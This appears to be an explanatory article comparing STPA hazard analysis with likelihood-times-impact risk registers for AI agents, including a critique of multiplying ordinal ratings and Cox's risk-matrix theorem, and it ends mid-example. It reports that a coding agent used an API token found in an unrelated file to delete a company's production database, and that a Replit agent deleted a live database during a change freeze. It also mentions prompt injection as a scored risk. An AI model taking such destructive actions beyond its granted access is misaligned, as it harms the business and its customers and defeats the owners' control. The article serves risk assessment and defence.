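# STPA Hazard Analysis and Likelihood-Times-Impact Risk Registers for AI Agents

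## Two ways of assessing the risk of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and uses tools to take actions such as running code, changing files or sending messages. Organisations that deploy agents usually assess them with a risk register, which lists possible harmful events and rates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an alternative from safety engineering. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then works out how each command in it could lead to harm.

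Suppose a small software company is considering a coding assistant. A developer would type a request, such as fixing a login error in the test system, and the assistant would read the code, run commands and edit files until the error was gone. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop such an agent follows, in which the model plans, sends a request to a tool (a tool call) if it needs one, and uses the result in its next round of planning. Some of this assistant's tool calls could change the company's customer database. Before switching it on, the owner has to work out what could go wrong and decide which safeguards to add, which problems to deal with first, and whether to deploy the assistant at all.

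PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using such an assistant in April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the assistant (the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found an API token, a digital key to another service, in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume belonged to the live database. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to collect a car. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later restored the data.

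### Risk registers

A risk register is an ordinary management tool that is not specific to AI. NIST's *Risk Register*, a glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a repository of information about risks, including what people have learned about them over time. The definition comes from Circular A-11, the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies on preparing their budgets. Engineers have also long rated hazards on a grid of severity and probability under MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety.

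Cybersecurity teams work in much the same way. Under NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), they describe scenarios in which a threat could exploit a weakness, record the likelihood and impact of each, and add the results to a risk register for the whole enterprise. Quinn, Chua and colleagues revised the parent report, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025), in November 2025, so this advice is current.

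*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), written for GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, already provides a draft risk register for AI agents. One of its worked examples, a hypothetical "Vibe Coder" that builds web apps for people who cannot program, is similar to the PocketOS assistant. In the draft register, 48 entries apply to the Vibe Coder. One is the overwriting or deletion of database tables or files, which Khoo and colleagues rate 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood. They based the likelihood on an earlier incident in which an agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database, with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025).

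After scoring, 25 of the 48 entries remain above the company's threshold, and the developers have to adopt safeguards for those. The owner then has a list of events, two ratings for each, the matching safeguards, and a judgement about residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

### STPA and its vocabulary

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of why accidents happen. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for practitioners, trace the ideas to systems theory, which engineers first used in the 1950s and 1960s for missile and early-warning systems that they could no longer understand piece by piece. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, says one motive for STAMP was to get beyond probabilistic risk assessment, because the probabilities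 are so hard to model accurately. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the aviation, defence and car industries use STPA widely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that the use of STPA on frontier AI has only recently begun.

Some of the terms are everyday words with narrower meanings. A loss, for Leveson and Thomas, is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable: a death, a leak of data, a ruined reputation. For PocketOS it might be a rental firm that cannot serve its customers. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. A live database without the current reservations is a hazard in this sense. If the records vanish at three in the morning and someone restores them by four, probably nobody suffers, but on a Saturday with a queue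 at the counter somebody will. Leveson and Thomas separate the two for a practical reason. The company has no say over when people turn up for their cars, whereas it does have some control over the state of its database. (Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the harm that results from a failure, which is closer to what STPA calls a loss.)

A controller is a person, organisation or machine that gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. The developer controls the assistant, which controls the database. A tool call that deletes a volume is a control action, while one that only reads a table collects feedback. Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls and can be wrong. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab makes a similar point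 without using the term, writing that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things, but an agent often has no model of the difference or has a wrong one.

An STPA analyst first identifies losses and hazards, then draws the control diagram, then lists commands that would be unsafe in some context, and finally develops scenarios that explain why a controller might give them. The analysis produces safety requirements, each traceable through a hazard to a loss. For the coding assistant, one requirement might be that no single command can make the live data unrecoverable. Basic STPA does not assign likelihoods at any step.

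### Events and inadequate control

The two methods also reflect different ideas of what causes an accident. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the older idea, a chain of events, with a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit people or equipment. Engineers can estimate the probability of the whole chain from the probability of each step, and they can put barriers between steps. Leveson and Thomas grant that this approach worked well enough for electromechanical equipment. But it assumes that events occur at random with a describable frequency, and in their view neither software nor people fit that assumption.

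In STAMP, inadequate control causes accidents. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can keep the system within its safety constraints, and leaves out probability and severity. Her main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Everyone believed that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, because scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Every safety feature had worked as designed until the vessels themselves gave way. STAMP also covers broken parts, but Leveson argues that a search for them would not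 have found this problem.

The PocketOS deletion is a less tidy example, though much of the machinery worked as built. According to Abdelwahab, the request carried a valid token, and Railway's API ran it as it would have run one from an ordinary deployment script. The token gave access to the whole account because Railway's setup process made that kind the easiest to create. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API was immediate. People using the API faced the same risk. In the forum thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer described deleting the wrong production volume with the same API call on April 13, eleven days before the agent's deletion. A Railway employee replied, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API documentation described the deletion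 as permanent.

Still, one part arguably did fail, since the agent guessed wrong. Khoo and colleagues have a category for this, "agent failure", and an owner could estimate its likelihood. An STPA analyst would describe the agent as a controller with a false process model, and would then ask why one wrong guess was enough to take down the business. Railway's repairs address that vulnerability without making the model any less likely to guess. The company extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and said it would make the reach of each token more obvious.

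A risk register could have held the same insight. Leveson criticizes engineering techniques that look for component failures, but a register can be used without adopting any theory of causes. Its owner can write "a token in a stray file opens the live database" in one row and "make deletions reversible" next to it. The format does require a pair of ratings, however, and those depend on the scorer's assumptions. Khoo and colleagues warn that capabilities can combine into risks that survive the listed safeguards. Yet they rate the impact of a deleted database at only 3 because the Vibe Coder's apps never leave the staging environment, and PocketOS's assistant was also working in staging.

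### The four jobs of a risk assessment

Whether STPA can replace a risk register depends on which decision the owner has to make, because a risk assessment serves four separate purposes.

One job of a risk assessment is to identify hazards, such as the token in the unrelated file, before the agent comes across them. A register contains the risks its writers thought of or took from a catalogue. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which keeps the list credible but leaves out accidents that have not happened to anyone yet. STPA gives the analyst a procedure for finding hazards, though whether it finds more of them in practice is an empirical question.

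The Singapore framework recommends controls for each risk that either limit the damage or make the failure less likely. In STPA, the analyst derives safeguards by restating each hazard as a constraint, then looking for ways the system could violate it. For example, a constraint might require that the live database always hold the current reservations, or that someone be able to restore them from a copy in time.

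A risk register also makes it easier to decide what to fix first. The assistant's owner has a limited number of engineers and cannot fix everything this month. Likelihood-times-impact scores immediately give an order, though it may not be a good one. STPA helps less with ranking because it doesn't estimate likelihood. Stakeholders can rank the losses, and each finding then takes the rank of the loss it traces back to, but a common way of losing a database gets the same rank as a very unlikely one.

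Finally, the assessment has to support a decision to deploy and leave a record of it. Someone must accept the residual risk and may later have to show what they knew at the time. A register works well for this because managers can read it alongside the company's financial and legal risks. An STPA analysis thoroughly documents how requirements follow from losses, but it doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable, so it could be excellent at finding hazards and still give little help to the person who has to approve deployment.

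### Who argues for which method

Advocates of STPA for AI mostly start from interactions. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) objects that current analyses examine the training data or the model in isolation, and so overlook hazards that arise between components or from the way a company develops its systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals what the appointment is for when it emails the user's coworkers. They want rules outside the model to block such messages outright, because even an unlikely leak of medical records may be unacceptable. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering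 Institute has also presented STPA for AI systems to practitioners in a webcast (SEI, 2026).

The advocates of STPA are fairly open about how early this work is. Barrett and colleagues cover one simple arrangement of controller and controlled process, and leave systems with several AI agents for later. *Unsafe at any AUC* is sympathetic to STAMP but treats the method's usefulness for AI as an open question. It also warns that a more detailed analysis may make it easier for people to mistake passing it for proof that the system is safe.

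The main argument for simple scoring is that it needs fewer specialist staff. Khoo and colleagues accept in-depth, customised assessments of each agent as an interim measure but call them unsustainable in the long run. With a shared register, developers fill in a form and a central team checks it. The staffing argument is serious for an organisation with hundreds of agents and a handful of safety engineers, but it does not show that the scores are right. Both worked examples are hypothetical, and Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation of their risks and controls to future work.

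Others want to replace both methods with proper quantification. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, object that STPA traces the path to a failure but does not estimate the remaining risk, and that static risk scores cannot represent failures that spread across several layers of a system. They propose calculating a residual risk for each path. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) focuses on the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and takes from STAMP the view that accidents come from inadequate control structures. These proposals would give the owner of the coding assistant a number for the remaining risk, which STPA does not provide. So far the number is hard to use in deciding whether to deploy, because Karim and colleagues have not calibrated their scores to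 money or physical damage and advise using them only for comparison.

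## How a risk register scores an AI agent

The draft register that Khoo and colleagues wrote for GovTech is part of a longer procedure, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which they published in December 2025. A development team describes its agent, looks up the risks that match the description, and rates each one for impact and likelihood. It then drops the low-rated risks, adopts safeguards for the others, and considers what could still go wrong. Most of this is looking things up, which a team that knows its agent can do quickly, but the two ratings take more judgement.

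### From a description to a list of risks

The description covers an agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are its language model, tools, instructions and memory. The design is how agents work together if there are several, what each one can access, and how people monitor them. The capabilities are what the agent can do on its own, such as searching the web, running code, making payments or changing files. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because several tools often do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. For instance, a connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent read other people's proposed changes and submit its own. Khoo and colleagues also expect people without technical training to find risks from actions easier to picture than risks from tools.

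The organisation's governance team identifies risks by combining each element of this description with a way of failing and a kind of harm. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or one of its tools may malfunction. The harms range from stolen data to hateful content. For example, an agent that manages files and data could make an error that slows down an application. The register entry for this risk is "overwhelming the database with poor, inefficient, or repeated queries". Some combinations make no sense, so the team has to judge which ones to include. Khoo and colleagues ended up with 46 risks, and a developer only has to consider those that apply to the agent.

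Their two worked examples are hypothetical, but GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide for teams using the framework, works through a system that the agency built. The system is a fact-checker whose six agents split a text into claims, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and judge the evidence. The guide lists 35 candidate risks for it.

### Ratings, thresholds and safeguards

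Impact runs from minimal to catastrophic and depends heavily on what the agent is used for. A made-up fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. The team rates likelihood from very rare to very likely, considering how easily someone could reproduce the failure and, for an attack, how much access the attacker would need. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and developers must act on a risk only if it reaches both.

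The first worked example is a research agent that clarifies a user's question, searches the web and writes a report. Khoo and colleagues count 38 applicable risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and the developers have to adopt or adapt 17 safeguards. One of the 10 is prompt injection from a malicious website, where the agent takes text on a page for instructions. It scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could do damage beyond the system itself, and 5 for likelihood, because the attack has worked in several real cases and needs no access to the system. In the second example, the Vibe Coder, 25 of 48 risks remain. The Vibe Coder can do more than the research agent, and its more cautious owner sets both minimums at 3.

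These counts do not match the rest of the paper. The full table of ratings for the research agent contains 27 different risks, of which 9 pass, and one risk appears twice with different impact ratings. The count of 48 risks for the Vibe Coder exceeds the 46 in the draft register. The counts probably refer to an earlier version of the register. The mismatch hardly affects the method, but Khoo and colleagues print the ratings for only one of the Vibe Coder's risks, so readers cannot check how the 48 risks were reduced to 25.

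That risk is "overwriting or deleting database tables or files", which scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues call such a deletion a major risk to the system's integrity even in a test environment. Their only evidence for the 4 is the news story about Replit, and they add that such failures are "relatively rare and not easily reproduced", which is odd support for the second-highest rating. The story shows that a coding agent can delete a database, but estimating how often this happens also requires knowing how many agents worked on databases without deleting anything. GovTech's fact-checker scores 1 on both for the same risk because its agents can only read from the database. This rating has much firmer support, since anyone can check the permissions.

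Khoo and colleagues sort the safeguards in the register by how strictly teams must follow them. Against deletion, they require versioning or soft deletion for cloud storage, so that the data is recoverable. At the next level down, they recommend human approval for destructive changes and no write access unless the agent strictly needs it. The delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion was a version of the required safeguard, which Khoo and colleagues had written down four months earlier. So a team could have got good advice from the register despite the weak likelihood rating. The ratings only determine whether a risk passes the threshold, and the same safeguards then apply whether its ratings multiply to 12 or to 25. Singapore's national framework for AI agents refers organisations to GovTech's framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework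 for agentic AI*.

The last step, judging residual risk, has no template. GovTech advises teams to ask how harm could still occur with the safeguards in place. The fact-checker's developers thought that a sophisticated prompt injection could get past the filters, that an early falsehood could spread through the later steps, and that the agents might misjudge which sources are authoritative in a technical field. They planned to watch for unusual activity, collect user feedback and begin with small pilots. The team had already listed the spread of early mistakes among its 35 candidate risks and dropped it after scoring it 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, but identified it again when thinking about the whole system without scoring it.

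### Risks that the thresholds leave out

Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can remove a worse risk and keep a milder one. Under the research agent's thresholds, a catastrophic risk (impact 5) with a likelihood of 3 drops out because the minimum likelihood is 4, while a risk with impact 3 and likelihood 4 stays in. Multiplying the ratings would rank the catastrophic risk first, at 15 against 12. The Vibe Coder's lower minimum has the same problem, since a risk with impact 5 and likelihood 2 drops out while one rated 3 on both stays in. No risk in the research agent's table has an impact of 5, so the thresholds removed no catastrophic risk in that example. For an agent that handles payments or medical records, a simple fix would be to have a person review every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. Khoo and colleagues do not include such a rule.

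In GovTech's fact-checker example, the team keeps only risks that score above a threshold of "3*3". This could mean that each rating has to exceed 3, or that their product has to exceed 9. A risk rated 5 and 2 would pass only under the second reading. Both readings select the same six risks in the example, because those risks score at least 16 and all the others score 6 or less.

The advice is to keep only risks that research or real cases support, and the same kind of evidence also raises the likelihood rating. A failure that nobody has demonstrated will therefore tend to score low even if it gets into the register. In the research agent's table, reproducing copyrighted text gets a 2 for likelihood because nobody has shown it in agents that summarise several web pages. Repeating personal information gets a 3 because the known attacks succeeded against language models but not, so far, against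 agents. Neither reaches the minimum of 4. Khoo and colleagues do give controversial content a 4 because they consider it easy to produce, although no academic paper has systematically demonstrated it. Still, a register of this kind will mostly reflect failures that have already happened or been demonstrated.

GovTech's guide partly makes up for this by telling teams to imagine the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. Other scoring schemes also rely on past incidents. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) derives 29 groups of vulnerabilities from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. AI developers do not seem much better at anticipating new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify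 previously unknown risks. Those frameworks concern catastrophic risks from advanced models, so the finding applies only loosely to a firm with a coding assistant.

### Other ways of combining the ratings

Multiplying impact by likelihood gives each entry a score from 1 to 25 and puts the entries in order, though multiplying ratings has mathematical faults. Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid that gives each pair of ratings a colour, often green, amber or red. The colours need not follow the product. The designer can make the cell for impact 5 and likelihood 1 red, although its product is only 5, so that someone looks at those entries. However, a matrix orders entries more coarsely than the product does, because all the red entries look equally urgent.

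Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part or step of a system can fail, adds a third factor, detection. The engineers rate severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply them to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. A high detection rating means that people or checks are unlikely to catch the failure in time. For example, the owner of a coding assistant might rate deletion of the live database at 9 for severity and 3 for occurrence. If nothing checks the tool call before it runs, detection might also be 9, for a risk priority number of 243. A rule that holds destructive commands for approval might lower detection to 2 and the risk priority number to 54, with no change to the model. Detection seems useful for scoring agents because they act so quickly that people often learn of a failure too late to stop it.

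Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out a related formula for the chipmaker Nvidia:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the score runs from 1 to 64. Higher values for detectability and predictability mean that a hazard is harder to detect or predict. Nvidia bases severity only on how long a problem lasts and how suddenly it starts, so permanently and instantly deleting a scratch table would be as severe as doing the same to every customer's records. An earlier screening step partly makes up for this. Nvidia rates the product's use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5, and the highest of the three becomes the rating for the whole product. An agent that acts without a user's approval gets a 5 and needs a detailed assessment and the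 approval of an independent committee.

One good feature of the formula is that each safeguard acts on a particular term. Simkin and colleagues give the example of a model that could spread disinformation. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less frequent, limiting the rate of requests slows its onset, and a watermark makes it easier to detect. Together, these safeguards lower the score from 49 to 5. The 49 must be a mistake, because the formula cannot produce any score between 48 and 64. Simkin and colleagues put little weight on the exact number and care more about comparing risks across models.

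Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, leave out likelihood. (This framework is separate from GovTech's, which has the same abbreviation.) They score the agent as a whole from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how many systems it can reach, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, where the recommended controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that low scores elsewhere could not offset one serious property. They also calculate an average to separate the lower tiers, but it never changes the result, because an agent gets into the lowest tier only if every score is 1, which makes the average 1 too.

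An assistant with access to a live database would normally land in the top tier, so its owner would know it needed strict controls without guessing how often it deletes things. But the tier does not help the owner decide which hazard to deal with first, because it applies to the whole agent. The tiers may not separate agents well either. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four land in the top tier and none in the lowest.

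The scores are also subjective, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their example agent makes purchases and payments but gets a 1 for its authority to act, the rubric's score for agents that can only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, which would have moved the agent from the middle tier to the top.

### Where likelihood ratings come from, and why they age

Teams that assess agents rarely have failure rates like those an engineer can often look up for a type of pump. In GovTech's examples, they rely on news reports, attacks from academic papers, and features of the system such as read-only access or a trusted search tool. Incident databases, which Muhammad and colleagues and Nvidia use, list failures but not the number of systems that ran without trouble. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but the attack's frequency depends on who wants to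 target the company. Singapore's national framework also tells organisations to consider the agent's autonomy and its access to sensitive data, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*.

Sometimes a language model proposes the ratings. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool in which a model reads an agent's code, or a description of it, and suggests impact and likelihood ratings with reasons for each. A person then reviews and corrects them. In a small pilot within GovTech, participants rated the tool's accuracy 4.4 out of 5 on average, although one noticed that it had missed a capability. This score reflects how accurate the assessments seemed to participants. Foo and colleagues did not compare the ratings with how often the failures occurred.

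Even a well-supported rating describes the agent only as it was on the day it was assessed. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), writing about financial institutions in *Recursive Governance*, point out that the provider of a language model can update it at any time. An agent that a bank validated yesterday may run on a different model today, even if nobody at the bank has changed anything. Someone may also edit the agent's instructions outside the normal approval process.

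Permissions change as well. If a developer gave the fact-checker write access to its database, the likelihood score of 1 for deletion would immediately be out of date. At PocketOS, the assistant got access to the live system without a developer's decision, by finding a token that opened it. Attackers also learn, and Khoo and colleagues note that filters trained on old attacks may miss new ones. If they do, the likelihood rises even though the agent hasn't changed.

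Muhammad and colleagues object that static scores make risks look more stable than they are. The usual response is to set rules for when to rescore. Liu and colleagues recommend rescoring whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or context change, and Nvidia also reassesses a product if a hazard occurs with high severity or frequency. These rules work for changes that the owner makes or notices. To catch other changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an automated inventory that checks for new model versions and blocks agents that fail their tests. So far they have tried it only in a simulation with 17 agents. An STPA control diagram also goes out of date when someone adds a tool, but an unannounced model update does not by itself change who controls what.

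### What a register does well

The best argument for a register is that it can cover many systems with little work on each. Singapore's government has more than 2,000 digital systems, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. Presumably few of them are agents yet, but GovTech wants to give every public officer an AI assistant that can take actions. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* applies the same argument to configuration changes and new capabilities, since nobody could assess each of those in depth. With a register, the governance team does much of the analysis once. When it learns of a new kind of attack, it adds a row, and all later assessments include it. Every participant in the ARCvisor pilot agreed that the tool cut assessment time by more than half compared with working by hand.

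However, GovTech Singapore's *For governance teams* allows 6 to 12 months to adapt the framework to an organisation, with its own list of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Assessing each agent takes little work only after this initial setup, so a company with one coding assistant would do better to borrow a finished register than to build its own.

People without specialist training can also use a register. Khoo and colleagues consider several threat-modelling methods too complex for developers who have not studied cybersecurity. Foo and colleagues designed ARCvisor for software developers and product managers. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages teams to use the governance structures and expertise they already have, which for many organisations will include a risk register.

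A register usually lists an owner for each risk. GovTech's draft has no column for one, a strange omission but easy to fix. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have the head of the business line assign an agent's impact rating and the chief risk officer countersign it, so the bank would know who approved the rating if the agent later deleted a database.

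## What goes wrong when likelihood and impact are multiplied

The owner of a register usually sorts the entries by score and works down from the top. Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, but multiplying them is a mistake because the ratings only rank risks. A risk with a likelihood rating of 4 is more likely than one with a 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. It could be ten or a hundred times as likely, depending on where someone drew the bands.

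### Ranks and quantities

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains the problem with Stevens's classification of scales. School grades and finishing places in a race are ordinal, so they have an order, but the gaps between them can be any size. Weights and probabilities are on a ratio scale, where 4 is twice 2, and multiplication only makes sense on a ratio scale. A team that turns a probability of 24% into a 4 moves from a ratio scale to an ordinal one. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet the same operation looks plausible when numbers replace the words.

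The order of the entries can depend on how someone numbered the bands. Suppose risk A is in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band, and risk B is in the second likelihood band and the third impact band. If the bands are numbered 1 to 5, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so B is more urgent. If they are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, another scheme that Krisper lists, A scores 16 and B scores 8, so A is more urgent. Adding the 1-to-5 ratings instead of multiplying them also puts A first, with sums of 6 for A and 5 for B. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, a practitioner's defence of the method, Talbot (2017) adds the ratings and remarks that multiplying them would give the same priorities, but multiplying would reverse the order of A and B.

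Multiplying likelihood by impact can rank the same two risks differently depending on whether the scale runs up or down. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 petroleum-industry papers, five of which number their bands downwards, so that 1 is the worst. On an upward five-point scale, a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, and a risk with 3 for both scores 9, so the second is more urgent. On a downward scale, the first risk's ratings become 5 and 1, and the second's stay the same. The scores are still 5 and 9, but a lower score now means a more urgent risk, so the ranking reverses.

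The same objection applies to FMEA's risk priority numbers. A fall from 243 to 54 shows that the approval rule helps, but not that it has removed three-quarters of the risk.

### Three risks from one assistant

Suppose the owner of a coding assistant has estimated three risks for the coming year. The likelihood bands break at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, and the impact bands at $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. The expected loss is the estimated likelihood times the estimated cost, which is roughly what the company would lose per year on average if it repeated the year many times.

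| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | $900,000 | 4 × 3 | 12 | $216,000 |
| B | 1.1% | $1.1 million | 3 × 4 | 12 | $12,100 |
| C | 6% | $1.1 million | 4 × 4 | 16 | $66,000 |

Range compression gives A and B the same score, although A's expected loss is about 18 times B's. C scores higher than A despite having less than a third of A's expected loss, which is a rank reversal.

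The example is somewhat unfair to the method, because A sits at the top of both its bands and B near the bottom of its own. But the bands are so wide that Risk A's cell covers expected losses from $5,000 (5% of $100,000) to $250,000 (25% of $1 million). The highest impact band is worse because it has no upper limit. JPT describes a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, which puts a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion loss, about what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

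The example has two separate faults, and the usual repair fixes only one of them. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one before, because they separate hazards of very different sizes better than equal bands do. The bands in the example already grow roughly this way, but the labels 1 to 5 hide it. The owner could label the likelihood bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and the impact bands 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Products of these labels roughly follow expected loss from band to band. A risk in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band would then score 10,000 instead of 5, and a risk in the middle of both scales would score 2,500 instead of 9.

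With the new labels, however, A scores 12,500, B 25,000 and C 125,000, so the largest of the three risks now ranks last. Relabelling fixes the multiplication, but it cannot restore the difference between 5% and 24%, which the owner lost by putting both in the same band.

Bands also mean that small changes in the estimates can change the score a lot. If a colleague estimates A at 26% and $1.1 million, its score rises from 12 to 20, but its expected loss rises by only about a third. Someone who wants a particular score can exploit this. Pickering and Cowley (2010) warn in *Risk Matrices* that assessors may adjust the ratings until they reach the answer they had in mind.

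An alternative is to multiply the original estimates instead of the ratings. As Pickering and Cowley observe, anyone who knows both numbers doesn't need a matrix to rank the risks. The usual reply is that nobody knows the numbers, which is mostly true for AI agents. If the owner can say only that A's likelihood is somewhere between 5% and 25%, no arithmetic will show whether A is a larger risk than C. Every method that uses a likelihood has this problem, including quantitative modelling. A rating also hides how unsure the owner was. Someone who thinks the likelihood is between 1% and 25% has to choose a 3 or a 4, and the next reader sees only that digit.

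### What Cox proved about coloured grids

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines how well a coloured risk matrix can agree with the underlying quantities. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out the theorem's conditions and most of its proof. The matrix's axes, likelihood and impact, each run from 0 to 1. The size of a risk is their product, and the colours are green, yellow and red.

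Cox's first condition, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. The second, betweenness, rules out a jump from green to red when likelihood and impact both rise slightly, so any path between the two must pass through another colour. The third, consistent colouring, would ideally give equal risks the same colour. No grid can do this completely, because points of equal risk form a downward-sloping curve while cell borders are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore requires it only for red and green and tolerates some inconsistency in the colours between them.

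The proof relies on curves of equal risk sloping downward. If a red cell and a green cell shared a border, the curve through the border's midpoint would have part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which breaks weak consistency. Red and green cells therefore can't share a border, so the grid needs at least three colours.

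Every cell in the left column contains risks with an impact close to zero, which are tiny however likely they are. A red cell there would therefore contain smaller risks than some in the green cell at the bottom left. The same argument applies to the bottom row, where the likelihood is close to zero. Together with the other two conditions, this gives Cox's theorem that the whole left column and bottom row must be green and that the second column and second row cannot contain any red.

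With equal bands, this leaves only one colouring for small grids. A three-by-three grid has five green cells, three yellow ones and one red one in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid has seven green, five yellow and four red. The four-by-four grid only just satisfies weak consistency, because the largest green risk (0.25 × 1) equals the smallest red one (0.5 × 0.5). Krisper reports two possible colourings for a five-by-five grid.

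The theorem requires the cell for the highest impact and lowest likelihood to be green, so a designer cannot make it red to catch rare catastrophes. Pickering and Cowley agree with Cox, giving the example of a meteorite strike, which would be fatal but hardly calls for preventive action. With the coding assistant's bands, though, no single colour suits that cell, because it would contain both a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million (an expected loss of $10) and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion (an expected loss of $1 million).

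Thomas and colleagues found that most of the 30 petroleum papers had illogically coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. They had narrowed 527 search results to these 30 by dropping papers from before 2000, keeping only those that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, and removing repeated examples. The mistakes therefore come from the method's advocates, who should have been among its more careful users, but the sample does not show how ordinary companies colour their matrices. According to JPT, the reviewers also found no published scientific study in which matrices improved risk-management decisions.

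Cox's best-known figure is that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Pickering and Cowley calculate a similar figure for a five-by-five grid with 3 red cells and 17 green ones. The grid can reliably rank two risks only when one is red and the other is green, and they put the chance of drawing such a pair at 3/25 × 17/25, or about 8%. But this counts only the pairs in which the red risk is drawn first, and counting both orders gives about 16%.

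About half of all pairs of risks have the same colour, so the grid ties them. Another third or so include one yellow risk, and the grid probably orders most of those correctly, though it doesn't guarantee this. Pickering and Cowley conclude that the grid fails to rank risks correctly over 90% of the time, which wrongly implies that it puts these pairs in the wrong order. All these percentages assume that risks are spread evenly over the grid, which real risks rarely are.

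### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's harshest result concerns risks that become less likely as they become more serious. Take a two-by-two grid with both axes divided at 0.5. Risks above 0.5 on both axes are high, those below 0.5 on both are low, and the other two cells are medium. Now suppose that all the company's risks lie on this line:

likelihood = 0.75 − impact

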